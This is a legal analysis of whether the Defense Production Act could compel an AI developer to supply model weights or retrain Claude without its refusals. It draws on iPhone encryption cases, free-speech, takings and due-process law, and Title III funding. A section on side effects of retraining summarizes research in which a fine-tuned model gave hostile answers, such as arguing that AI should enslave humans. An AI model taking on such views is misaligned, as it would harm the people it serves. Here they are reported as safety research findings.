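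If the government wants the weights themselves, the company does not need to build anything new. For the Pentagon's systems, it may not need to deliver anything either. The district court found that Anthropic's role there ends when it provides the model to the department or a prime contractor, so a working copy is already on computers that Anthropic does not control. The government may lack permission to copy and retrain the file, and perhaps the technical access to do so, and it might seek these from the contractor as well as from Anthropic.

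If a model runs only on the company's own computers, the government would need to get the weights file from the company. The allocation power covers materials, which probably include a private weights file. But allocating usually means dividing a supply among its users, and taking a copy of the asset that produces the supply is closer to requisition. The company could also raise trade-secret claims.

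### Is retraining "development"?

The government's best textual argument for retraining relies on one word in the act's definition of services, which FindLaw reprints: the "development" of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein raises the possibility that the government would describe retraining Claude in this way. The argument would run as follows:

1. The President designates advanced AI as a critical technology.
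2. A Claude model is a material that employs that technology, so it is a critical technology item.
3. Retraining is effort needed to develop the item, so it is a service.
4. The President may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, so he may direct Anthropic's retraining work to the model that the Pentagon wants.

The definition of "domestic source" also gives the argument some support. The official text on GovInfo defines the term partly by where a business carries out the research, development and engineering required under a government contract for a critical technology item, so Congress evidently expected some of these contracts to involve development. But the definition describes businesses that already have such contracts, and it does not settle whether the government may force a contract on a business that has refused one.

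The President could easily make the designation, so Anthropic would do better to contest the second step. The government would probably classify hosted Claude as a service when ordering access, but it would need to classify the weights as a material when ordering retraining. The two positions are compatible, since a company can supply both a material and a service, but the classification of the weights is less certain.

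The last step is the weakest, because the definition establishes only which activities count as services. The power to act on those services has to come from section 101(a), which uses the verbs "require" and "allocate". If an AI company sells model development to several customers, the President can plausibly allocate that work by putting the Pentagon first, but that does not mean he can specify a new model and make the company invent it. If he could, the same reasoning would let him direct a drug company's laboratories, since research on a medicine is also effort needed for development.

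The structure of the act also suggests that Title I does not let the President order companies to develop whatever he needs. Title III, as Neenan and Nicastro summarize it, relies on incentives instead of orders, and the President would have less reason to pay companies to develop things if Title I already let him order them to do it. This argument is not decisive, because Congress may have wanted him to have both methods, and a compelled contract also pays the company. But together with the major questions doctrine, it gives a court a reasonable basis for wanting clearer words than "development" in a list of definitions.

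### What the FBI wanted Apple to write

Two cases about locked iPhones are the nearest precedents for an order to weaken a product's safety features. The better known case began after the attack in San Bernardino, California, on 2 December 2015. The FBI had a warrant to search an iPhone 5C that one of the attackers had used, and the phone's owner consented, but the contents were encrypted behind a passcode. The phone's security features could erase the data after ten wrong guesses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases.

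On 16 February 2016 the government asked a federal court in California to make Apple help. The US Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* argued that Apple had the "exclusive technical means" to complete the search. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym granted the request that day, before Apple had been heard. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple's assistance to do three things:

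- bypass or disable the erase function;
- let the FBI submit guesses electronically, instead of by hand on the screen;
- remove any delay between guesses that the phone's software added on purpose.

The order suggested that Apple do this by writing a software file and signing it so that the phone would accept it as genuine. The file would run in the phone's temporary memory without changing the installed operating system, and Apple would code it to work only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone on its premises while the FBI sent passcode guesses remotely. It could also propose another method, tell the government its reasonable costs, and apply for relief within five business days if it thought the burden unreasonable.

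Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, complained that the FBI wanted the company "to create an operating system that does not exist", and Apple's lawyer repeated the remark in testimony to Congress, according to AFP's *Judge sides with Apple in NY drug probe iPhone case* (2016).

The court never ruled on the objection. On 28 March the government reported that it had got into the phone without Apple, and the next day Pym (2016) withdrew her order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot in *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*. The California case shows that a judge was willing to sign such an order at the government's request, but it did not decide whether the order was lawful. It also shows that a claim of necessity may deserve little weight, since within six weeks the government found an alternative to the means it had called "exclusive".

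### The refusal in New York

In both cases the government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". Courts use it to fill procedural gaps that Congress did not foresee. In 1977 the Supreme Court had upheld an order under the act requiring a telephone company to help the FBI install a device for recording dialed numbers.

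The New York case concerned the iPhone of Jun Feng, a suspect in a methamphetamine conspiracy. The government asked for less than in the California case. Feng's phone ran an older operating system that Apple could already unlock, and Apple had helped the government get into phones at least 70 times before. The government stressed that it was not asking Apple to develop any new capability. Accounts of the Apple dispute sometimes miss this difference. Rozenshtein, for example, describes both cases as attempts to make Apple write custom software.

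Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused the request anyway, holding in *Memorandum and Order* (2016) that it was not "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". Congress had considered requiring companies like Apple to give this kind of help, but had not done so. A 1994 wiretapping law, for instance, imposed duties on telephone carriers but exempted information services. Orenstein reasoned that if courts could use the All Writs Act to grant any power Congress had not prohibited, the executive could obtain from a judge what it had failed to obtain from Congress.

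Orenstein also found that all three factors courts take from the telephone case favored Apple. On closeness, Apple had no connection to Feng's crime beyond having made his phone and licensed its software. On burden, he considered not only the engineering time, which was small for a single phone, but also the company's freedom to choose "the kind of corporation it aspires to be". He had asked the government whether a court could make a drug company with moral objections supply drugs for executions, and the government offered no principled limit on such orders. On necessity, he did not accept that the government needed Apple, because it had told another court that its own technicians could bypass an iPhone's passcode.

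According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*, the government appealed on 7 March 2016 and dropped the case in April after somebody gave investigators the passcode. As a result, no appeals court has approved or rejected Orenstein's reasoning, and a magistrate judge's decision does not bind other courts.

### What carries over to the Defense Production Act

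Most of that reasoning depends on the weakness of the All Writs Act. Orenstein could find no law in which Congress had told companies to do this work, but he acknowledged that a legislature is "free to explicitly authorize law enforcement agents to conscript private assistance". The DPA expressly requires companies to accept and perform contracts. Rozenshtein is right that the government would have a stronger legal basis against Anthropic than the FBI had against Apple.

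The three factors that courts weigh under the All Writs Act also mostly do not apply under Title I. Title I does not require any link between the company and a crime. It has no test of unreasonable burden, so a company's wish to be a certain kind of corporation would not count for much by itself. The President decides what national defense requires, whereas in the New York case the government had to prove necessity to a judge. But the DPA covers only national defense, which would ordinarily exclude drugs for executions. The government could not identify a limit of this kind for the All Writs Act.

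One part of Orenstein's reasoning still applies fairly well to a demand for model weights. He thought it absurd to let the executive use a general law to exercise a specific power that Congress had repealed. In demanding weights, the government would be using a general power to allocate materials in place of the requisition power in Title II, which Congress allowed to lapse. The comparison is imperfect because Congress may put less thought into letting a power expire than into repealing one.

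Orenstein's concern about new products also remains relevant, though it was only a side remark in the New York case. He said the government was claiming in California that a court could make Apple "create a brand new product that impairs the utility of the products" it sells. A general power to compel production does not obviously include a power to make a company work against its own product. Judges also prefer readings of a statute that avoid serious constitutional questions, a rule that Orenstein applied. A court troubled by the free-speech implications of forced retraining could therefore read "services" narrowly and avoid ruling on the free-speech question.

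An order to retrain Claude would be harder to write than the California order. Apple's software had three functions, and an engineer could test each one on the iPhone. A language model may answer the same request differently on two occasions, as Anthropic explains in its complaint, so "stop refusing" is not a complete specification. The government would have to specify a set of test requests and an acceptable refusal rate. Even if the retrained model met that target, it might have changed in ways the tests did not cover.

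### Side effects of retraining

Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, argue that removing trained safety behavior produces "a fundamentally different system" that behaves unpredictably in high-stakes settings. The three are lawyers at Jones Walker and cite no experiments to support this, but research on the question exists.

The best-known experiment is in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. When they then asked it a selection of open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, about a fifth of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained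 similar flawed code but the user requested it for a computer security class, so what the model learned seems to have depended on the apparent intent behind the code as well as its content.

This supports Anthropic's general point that a company cannot assume a narrow change will have only narrow effects. It is less direct evidence about removing refusals. Betley and colleagues also tested models trained to go along with harmful requests, and these were much less likely to show the broad hostility, so a model that refuses less does not necessarily become malicious in its other behavior.

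Some of the damage may also be reversible. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred examples of good behavior were enough to restore a model that had gone wrong in this way. But the developer must first notice the problem, and one working to a delivery date, with tests that cover only the behavior the customer ordered, might not.

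Claude Gov is evidence against the strongest version of the objection. Anthropic trained it to refuse less in certain situations and then sold it to defense and intelligence agencies, and the district court found no complaints about its performance outside the negotiations over use limits. A careful developer can apparently relax some of a model's behavior without damaging the rest. But Anthropic chose those changes itself and tested the models for safety before supplying them. None of the changes was meant to prepare Claude to select targets without human oversight.

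In court, the research would do more to help a company argue that the retrained model is a different product than to help it argue that it can't do the retraining. If a small amount of training can alter a model's answers on unrelated subjects, a retrained Claude is hard to describe as the old product with one feature removed. The President could still find the company capable of producing it. The government might respond by accepting the risk in the contract, but it would then receive a model that its maker did not vouch for. If the government took the weights and retrained them without Anthropic, it would also have to find the side effects without the people who knew the original model best.

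## Free speech, property and due process limits

Even if the Defense Production Act (DPA) authorizes an order to remove safety features, the order must comply with the Constitution. A company could object that the order compels it to speak, takes its property, or denies it due process. The speech objection matters most to a company like Anthropic, because a court that accepts it can block the order, while the usual remedy for a taking is money. No court has yet applied any of these objections to a DPA order for software, so the arguments draw on cases about encryption, social media, raisins and wedding websites.

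### The compelled-speech argument

The First Amendment stops the government from forcing people to speak as well as from silencing them. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), for example, the Supreme Court held that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag. Applied to an order to retrain a model, the argument has three premises:

1. Computer code can be speech.
2. A developer's choices about what its model will and won't say are editorial choices, like a newspaper's.
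3. Retraining the model on the government's instructions makes the developer create expression that it rejects.

If a court accepted all three, the order would probably have to survive strict scrutiny, which requires it to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to that interest. National defense is a compelling interest. The government would have a harder time showing narrow tailoring against Anthropic, because other AI companies have accepted "any lawful use".

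Apple made a similar argument in the San Bernardino case, which ended before the court ruled on it.

### Code that speaks and code that works

In the 1990s the US government required a license to export encryption software, and it treated posting the software online as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, challenged the rules. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained it. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case but never issued another. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but still upheld an order that barred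 a hacker magazine from posting it.

*Corley* shows the limits of the first premise. A program communicates to people who read it, but it also does something when a computer runs it. The court thought the order was aimed at what the program did, so it applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial government interest and a reasonably close fit between that interest and the restriction. *Junger* also called for intermediate scrutiny.

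The government would say that it wants a retrained Claude for the work Claude does, not for what the weights communicate. That seems right about the file itself. A programmer can learn an encryption method by reading Bernstein's code, but almost nobody learns anything by reading billions of numbers. Anthropic would have a stronger argument if it relied on the choices its staff made in producing the weights.

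### Who chooses what a model says?

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards.

FIRE (2026), a free-speech organization, extends this reasoning to AI in a brief that four other groups joined. It argues that Claude works only because people at Anthropic give it editorial directions, so the government cannot remove a model's safeguards, just as it cannot tell a newspaper what to print. Anthropic does make many value judgments in training Claude. It writes a long document of principles, which it calls Claude's constitution, and trains the model to follow it. The D.C. Circuit described this training in much the same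 way when it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Its opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". The government relied on Claude's built-in restrictions to win that case, so it would find it awkward to argue in another that Claude's training is merely technical.

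The second premise is still in doubt. The majority in *Moody* said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior. Justice Barrett asked whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice if they tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides which posts are hateful. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, pointed out that even the people who build AI models often do not understand the models' decisions. Rozenshtein mentions this skepticism and calls the question "genuinely unsettled".

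These doubts apply mainly to a model's individual answers, which nobody at the company selects, and less to a refusal that the company planned. If Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to choose bombing targets, people at Anthropic made that decision, even if they cannot predict the wording of each refusal.

In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold at an early stage of a lawsuit that a chatbot's output was speech, but she left the question open. The mother of a 14-year-old boy had sued Character.AI, whose chatbot he talked to before he killed himself, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. The parties have since agreed to settle.

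FIRE cites two later rulings in favor of protection, but both offer only limited support. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit compared algorithms that follow human editorial directions to traditional media, yet it left most of California's restrictions on personalized feeds for minors in force. In *X.AI v. Bonta* (March 2026), a federal trial court in California applied First Amendment scrutiny to an AI company's claims, but the dispute was about what a developer must disclose about its training data, not an order to change a model.

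### Training a model to express what its maker rejects

The third premise relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). Lorie Smith wanted to design custom wedding websites, but not for same-sex couples, and Colorado's antidiscrimination law would have required her to serve them too. The Supreme Court held six to three that the state could not make her create expressive work with a message she disagreed with.

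In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (2026), Özden, then a third-year law student at Cornell, applies the case to model training. Özden argues that Anthropic expresses itself before any user types a word, first by writing the constitution and then by training the model, when researchers judge whether Claude refuses too much or too little and when to stop training. Özden treats the weights as the finished work, like the website in Smith's case.

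This version of the argument avoids Judge Conway's question because it does not depend on whether the model's answers are the company's speech. It also covers a demand for the weights. Özden points out that if only the answers were protected, the government could make Anthropic retrain Claude and hand over the weights. The government could then run the model itself, and the answers would no longer be Anthropic's speech. FIRE's brief relies more on the answers, so it is more vulnerable to this tactic.

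Anthropic would have to prove that Claude's answers are expressive and that people would recognize them as Anthropic's speech. Smith did not have to prove the equivalent in *303 Creative v. Elenis*, because Colorado had agreed that her websites would be expressive and that visitors would know they were her work. An analyst who uses Claude on a classified network to ask about satellite photographs is unlikely to take the answer for Anthropic's opinion, and the public would never see it.

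The government would also cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Some law schools had restricted military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. Congress responded by withdrawing federal funds from universities that gave military recruiters less access than other employers. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent. It held that the law regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech, and that the schools remained free to criticize the military's policy. The schools had to send emails and post notices for the recruiters, but the Court considered this speech incidental to the conduct. It added that Congress could have imposed the duty directly, under its power to raise and support armies.

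*FAIR* is a very good precedent for an order that only gives the Pentagon access to Claude, because Anthropic could supply the service and keep denouncing the Pentagon's plans for it. It is a weaker precedent for retraining, because the law schools had to let recruiters in but did not have to rewrite their courses. They also owed the military only the access that other employers got, whereas no other customer would receive a model retrained for the Pentagon.

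Courts may hesitate to accept Özden's argument that training a model's values is protected expression, because any law controlling those values would then have to survive strict scrutiny. Özden imagines a 2036 law that forbids training civilian robots to kill, passed after robot bodyguards shoot innocent people. But Özden also imagines a law requiring every model to support the current president's policies, which the government could probably pass if training had no protection.

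Özden proposes that legislators regulate what the machine does. A law that bans robots from killing people lets the manufacturer comply by adding a software filter or a mechanical lock. Özden thinks intermediate scrutiny would apply if retraining were the only way to comply with such a neutral law.

An official drafting a DPA order could use the same solution. The order could list tasks that the delivered model must complete and leave the method to Anthropic, rather than specify which values to train into Claude. An order for a model that labels vehicles in drone footage would then look like an ordinary product specification. The free speech argument would be strongest against an order that dictated opinions, such as one requiring Claude to call a particular war just.

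How strict a court would be is also uncertain. In *303 Creative*, Justice Gorsuch did not say that he was applying strict scrutiny, and Özden acknowledges that the opinion reads more like a flat ban on compelled speech. FIRE argues that national security does not lower the standard, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Court refused to lower it there but still upheld a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups, largely because it deferred to the government's view of the danger.

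### If the order only lifts contract limits

The compelled-speech argument is much weaker if the government leaves the model alone and removes only the contractual restrictions. In *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), the law professor Michael Dorf explains why with an imaginary company that sells its humane animal traps to the National Park Service on condition that the service uses them only to relocate wolves and coyotes. The service then demands the right to any lawful use, apparently so that it can kill the animals to benefit ranchers. The company refuses on principle and may say so publicly, but the refusal itself is conduct, not speech. Dorf notes that employers who objected to covering contraception in their health plans relied mainly on a religious freedom statute, not on free speech.

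Dorf makes an exception for custom-made expression and thinks Claude might qualify because a language model is partly built out of expression. An order that only lifts contract limits does not fall under the exception, because it does not require anyone at Anthropic to write or train anything.

*Does the First Amendment Protect Anthropic from Hegseth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that making the company allow uses it opposes might also be compelled speech. That argument is hard to reconcile with *FAIR*, and it would turn almost any refusal to do business into speech. Anthropic could point out that its usage policy states its values, but the company could still publish the policy and explain that the government had forbidden it to enforce two of the clauses.

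The facts of the February dispute would also weaken a claim by Anthropic that Hegseth's threat involved forced expression. Özden assumes that the company could have satisfied the Pentagon only by rewriting Claude's constitution, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found that the limits on the Pentagon's use were purely contractual. That finding did help Anthropic show that it could not sabotage a deployed model.

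Filters are an intermediate case. The EFF, a digital rights group that joined FIRE's brief, says that making a company rewrite its code to remove guardrails compels different expression. That argument applies more strongly to a filter the company can remove only by rewriting code than to one it can switch off for a single customer.

Anthropic's lawsuits have not settled these questions. Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects the company's public advocacy on AI safety, but they disagreed about whether the government had retaliated for it. Neither decided whether the safeguards themselves are speech, and the district court expressly left open Anthropic's claims of content and viewpoint discrimination. The appeals court's reasoning supports Dorf's distinction, though. It treated the refusal of a contract term as separate from the advocacy and wrote that "the nub of this dispute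 was contractual", in a passage that Reason reprinted in *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

That ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Morse (2026) says in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably grant it.

### Model weights as property

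The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to register its pesticides. From 1972 to 1978, federal law let companies mark such data as trade secrets and guaranteed its confidentiality. The Court held that the agency would take Monsanto's property if it disclosed that data or used it to assess a competitor's product. The Court found no taking for data submitted after 1978, because Monsanto knew by then that the agency might use the data and submitted it anyway to register its products.

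A private weights file fits the idea of a trade secret well, since it is valuable largely because competitors lack it and the company works hard to keep it secret. If the government forced Anthropic to hand over the file, Anthropic would have a better case than Monsanto had for its later data, because Anthropic would not have traded the secret for a benefit.

The copy of Claude already running on the Pentagon's classified systems is a harder case because Anthropic supplied it willingly. The outcome would depend on the contract terms. If they prohibited copying and retraining, Anthropic's position would resemble Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978.

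In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government took property when it required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for it, 47 percent in one year, under a Depression-era program to support prices. The Court said the Constitution protects personal property from seizure just as it protects land. But the growers lost physical goods, whereas Anthropic would still have Claude after the government copied the file, so the government could argue that it had not taken anything.

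*Monsanto* largely answers that argument, because the Court regarded the right to exclude others as central to a trade secret. But if the Pentagon kept its copy on a classified network, Anthropic's competitors would gain nothing from it. Anthropic would mainly lose the fee it could have charged, and would bear some risk of a leak. The government would probably still owe compensation, but less of it.

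An order to serve the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms is much less likely to be a taking. The company would keep its model and its other customers, and the government would pay for the service. When a rule restricts a business without seizing anything, courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Losing two clauses of a usage policy is a small loss under that test. Engineers might resign in protest, but takings law generally does not compensate for such indirect losses.

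Customers who lose computing time to a rated order have even less chance of compensation. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the year, so a firm called Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of that steel. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government had frustrated Omnia's contract but had not taken it, and so owed Omnia nothing.

### Why the remedy is usually money

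An owner usually cannot stop a taking. Under *Monsanto*, a court will not issue an injunction if a law authorizes the government to take the property for public use and the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. The Supreme Court repeated this rule in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). The owner sues in the Court of Federal Claims, as a copyright holder does when the government uses software without a license.

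The rule applies only to takings that a law authorizes, which is why the steel companies got an injunction against Truman. A court would therefore first have to decide whether Title I covers model weights. If it does not, Anthropic could ask the court to block an order to hand them over. If it does, the Takings Clause would probably entitle Anthropic only to payment. The raisin growers avoided this rule by raising the taking as a defense to a fine, but the farm statute they were fined under had its own procedure for challenges.

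Deciding how much to pay would also be hard. Compensation is normally the market price, but companies that keep their best models' weights private do not usually sell them. Experts would have to work from training costs, revenue forecasts or investors' valuations of the whole company, and these could give very different figures.

A company might struggle to get even a temporary block on an order if the harm looked financial. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered Anthropic's case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. A company that objects to an order on principle therefore has good reason to present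 its case as one about speech.

### Vague orders and late hearings

Due process requires that people be able to tell what the law demands of them. Courts apply this rule more strictly when disobedience is a crime, as it is under the DPA, or when the law affects speech. An order not to enforce two clauses of a usage policy would be clear enough. An order to retrain Claude "for any lawful use" would be too vague, because lawyers disagree about which kinds of surveillance are lawful. Anthropic also could not tell when it had done enough unless the order specified test requests and a passing score.

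Due process also usually entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government deprives it of something important. The two courts in Anthropic's cases disagreed about how urgent a situation must be to justify skipping notice and a response, though they were reviewing different designations under different statutes. The district court held that Anthropic should have been heard first. It found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology works and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake.

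The D.C. Circuit thought a fair opportunity to respond after the decision was enough. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic learned of the decision by email on 4 March and received the supporting materials on 19 March. It then responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June.

A company challenging a DPA order could not simply reuse Anthropic's argument from the district court. That argument relied on damage to Anthropic's reputation combined with its exclusion from government work, and a DPA order would cause neither, since it would treat the company as essential. The company would instead need to show that the order threatened its property, a theory the district court did not address. Secret weights would qualify as property more easily than a preference for certain contract terms. An early hearing would also matter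 most for weights, because a company that won its case a year later might never be sure that every copy was gone, while the government could still restore a deleted contract clause.

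## Financial incentives, information demands and voluntary agreements

Most of the constitutional objections disappear if a company agrees to the government's terms, and the DPA gives the government ways to seek agreement. Title III lets it pay companies to expand production, and section 708, in Title VII, lets competitors cooperate on defense problems without breaking antitrust law. Section 705, also in Title VII, is compulsory but only requires companies to disclose information.

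### Loans, guarantees and purchases

Section 301 lets an agency guarantee a private lender's loan to a company. Section 302 lets the government lend the money itself, and section 303 lets it buy products, promise to buy them later, or pay to develop production capabilities. As codified, section 302 is aimed at shortfalls of industrial resources, critical technology items and essential materials. Section 301 also covers services essential to the national defense, so a guarantee could support a bank loan for a data center that runs AI models for the Pentagon.

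Section 303 fits software best. The U.S. Code includes among its purposes the "rapid transition of emerging technologies" from commercial research to defense uses, which describes adapting a commercial AI model for military work quite well. Before signing a contract under the section, the President must determine in writing, without delegating the decision, that:

- the industrial resource, material or critical technology item is essential to the national defense;
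- American industry is unlikely to provide it in time unless the government acts;
- a purchase or other action under the section is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need.

The President must also notify two congressional committees of the shortfall. Before spending on a single shortfall can exceed $50 million, the government must notify the committees of the proposed action and wait 30 days, and Congress must pass an act authorizing the higher amount. Suppose the Pentagon finds a shortage of models that can translate intercepted radio traffic, and awards $30 million to one developer and $15 million to another. A third award of $10 million would bring the total to $55 million and trigger these requirements, even if it went to a different developer, because the limit applies to the whole shortfall. The government might avoid them by describing the need as two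 separate shortfalls, since section 303 does not specify how broadly to define one.

| Tool | Possible use for AI | Extra rule above $50 million | Under H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | A bank lends a cloud company money for servers | Notify two committees | Notify them above $100 million |
| Loan | The government lends a developer money for servers | Notify two committees | Notify them above $100 million |
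| Section 303 purchase or commitment | The government promises to buy three years of computing time | Notify, wait 30 days and obtain an act of Congress | Notify them above $100 million |

The President can waive the section 303 requirements during a declared national emergency, or if he determines that action is necessary to avert a shortfall that would "severely impair national defense capability". The Congressional Research Service says that Presidents have used this waiver "with some regularity", including in each of several energy determinations in April 2026. H.R. 7688, the House bill to rewrite the act, would abolish the waiver.

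On 13 February 2026, eleven days before Hegseth met Amodei, President Trump waived the findings, the notices and the spending limits for a long list of defense supply chains. His memorandum, printed in the Federal Register (2026), covers areas such as aircraft, shipbuilding, satellites and electronics, but does not name software or AI. It introduces the list with the word "include", so the list may not be complete, and software that flies a drone could reasonably count as part of the aircraft supply chain. A general-purpose model for intelligence analysts would be harder to place in one of the listed supply chains.

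The government uses Title III far less often than rated orders. GAO's *Defense Production Act* reports that the agencies it examined made 222 Title III investments from fiscal year 2018 to 2024, worth about $3.2 billion, or an average of roughly $14 million each. The same agencies placed more than 2.5 million priority ratings in that period.

### What limits the production of software?

The act's provision on incentives, *Strengthening domestic capability* in the U.S. Code, refers to expanding the "productive capacities" of domestic sources. For a shipyard, that means docks, cranes and welders. A software company does not need money to make more copies of a finished program, but Title III could help with whatever limits its ability to develop new software or to run it for more customers.

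Section 303 applies most easily to computing power. It lets the government install its own equipment in privately owned "plants, factories, and other industrial facilities" and later sell that equipment to the owner. If a data center counts as an industrial facility, the Pentagon could put servers in a developer's building and use them for defense work. It could also pay to enlarge the building. Neither step would take capacity from the developer's other customers, whereas a rated order might.

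A lack of data can hold up development when a model has to do something unusual. A model that recognizes damaged bridges from the air, for example, requires thousands of labeled pictures of them, and the government could pay someone to collect and label these. The pictures would be an industrial resource only on a generous reading, but the section also covers the "development of production capabilities", and a developer cannot build the model without the pictures.

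Shortages of engineers are harder to fix quickly with money. Title III has paid for training in other fields. The Department of Defense's web page for the program, *Defense Production Act Title III*, announces $6.56 million in August 2024 for Montana Technological University to train workers in extractive technologies. A similar award could train people to test AI models, but that might take years. H.R. 7688 would let agencies direct part of their assistance to recruiting and retaining workers in "defense-critical occupations". It would also let private experts volunteer for temporary government service, which might bring a few experienced AI engineers into the Pentagon sooner.

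The government has already used Title III for software, on a small scale. Department of Defense's *DOD Announces $84.4 Million in Defense Production Act Title III COVID-19 Actions* describes $13.4 million for five companies in the small-drone industry, paid from pandemic relief money:

- AirMap received $3.3 million to develop and integrate software for planning missions, analyzing them afterwards and managing drone traffic.
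- Skydio received $4 million to improve its flight controller's hardware and software, along with its data link.
- ModalAI received $3 million for a flight controller that would let drones avoid obstacles and navigate without GPS.
- Graffiti Enterprises received $1.5 million to adapt a data link, which included software work on security.
- Obsidian Sensors received $1.6 million for a thermal camera.

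AirMap's award is the clearest precedent because the money went to software and the engineers who integrated it, with no factory involved. It shows officials were willing to treat software development as part of the defense industrial base. It is weak evidence about large AI models, since $3.3 million would cover very little of the cost of developing one and AirMap took part voluntarily.

The Pentagon's $30.4 billion request for fiscal year 2027 would make Title III's budget much larger. Software is not among the main items the Congressional Research Service highlights, which are $6.8 billion for chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic and critical materials, and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

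### Paying for a separate model

If the Pentagon wanted a model that would analyze surveillance records without the commercial version's refusals, it could offer a developer $40 million to train a separate variant and promise to buy access to it for three years. The developer's commercial model would stay unchanged. Because the developer had agreed to the work, nobody would need to decide whether retraining is "development" under the act or whether the government can compel a company to make a new product. The contract could also settle who holds the weights, which tests the model must pass and who bears any losses it causes.

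Section 303 makes such a promise more attractive by letting the government commit to purchases for up to ten years and pay in advance. These commitments and payments are exempt from most other legal limits on government purchases, but not from the law against spending money that Congress has not provided.

The President could still have trouble making the required findings. If several developers already offer their models for "any lawful use", he would struggle to say that industry won't supply one without help. He would also have to explain why Title III was more practical than an ordinary development contract, such as the July 2025 agreement under which Anthropic was to design a prototype for the Pentagon. A waiver would remove both legal obstacles, but for a modest variant, an ordinary contract would probably still work just as well.

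Money also doesn't help if the developer objects on principle. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits even under threat of losing government business, and a larger contract might not have changed its mind. The government could instead pay a rival to build a model that does what Claude does for the Pentagon, since Section 303 expressly allows it to fund "substitutes" for critical technology items and other industrial resources. This would take longer than deleting two clauses from Anthropic's contract, but it would give the Pentagon a supplier that wanted the work. The option also weakens any claim that compulsion is the only way to get a model without those limits.

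### Buying part of the company

In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, a purchase that would make the department the largest shareholder. The company told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the department was acting under section 303. The amount was eight times the $50 million limit, so the purchase needed either a waiver or an act of Congress.

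The Congressional Research Service notes that section 303 does not explicitly authorize equity investments. The government can rely on the section's broad instruction to "make provision" for developing production capabilities, since buying new shares gives a company money to expand. The counterargument is that the section then specifies purchases of industrial resources and critical technology items, and a share in a mine is neither. Some members of Congress have asked for more information about the legal basis for these investments.

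A government equity stake could affect an AI company's safety features without an order under Title I. The government might make its investment conditional on a looser usage policy, or negotiate a say in later changes to that policy. A company that needed cash could find such terms hard to refuse. Grabow objects more generally that administrations of both parties have used the act to subsidize favored industries. An ownership stake also gives officials a continuing reason to favor one company over its competitors.

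The text of H.R. 7688 before the U.S. House of Representatives would allow limited equity investments. The government could not acquire shares under the act if that would leave it holding 15 percent or more of a company. The official in charge of the act's fund would first have to report that the company could not raise more equity privately "on commercially reasonable terms". Within ten days of investing, the government would have to send Congress the investment documents, including the terms of any governance rights. It would also have to try to sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible.

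For a leading AI company, the condition about private investors would matter more than the 15 percent cap, because a company that can readily raise billions of dollars from them would not qualify. The rules would make it easier for the government to invest in a small developer or a struggling data-center company, where its money would also buy more influence.

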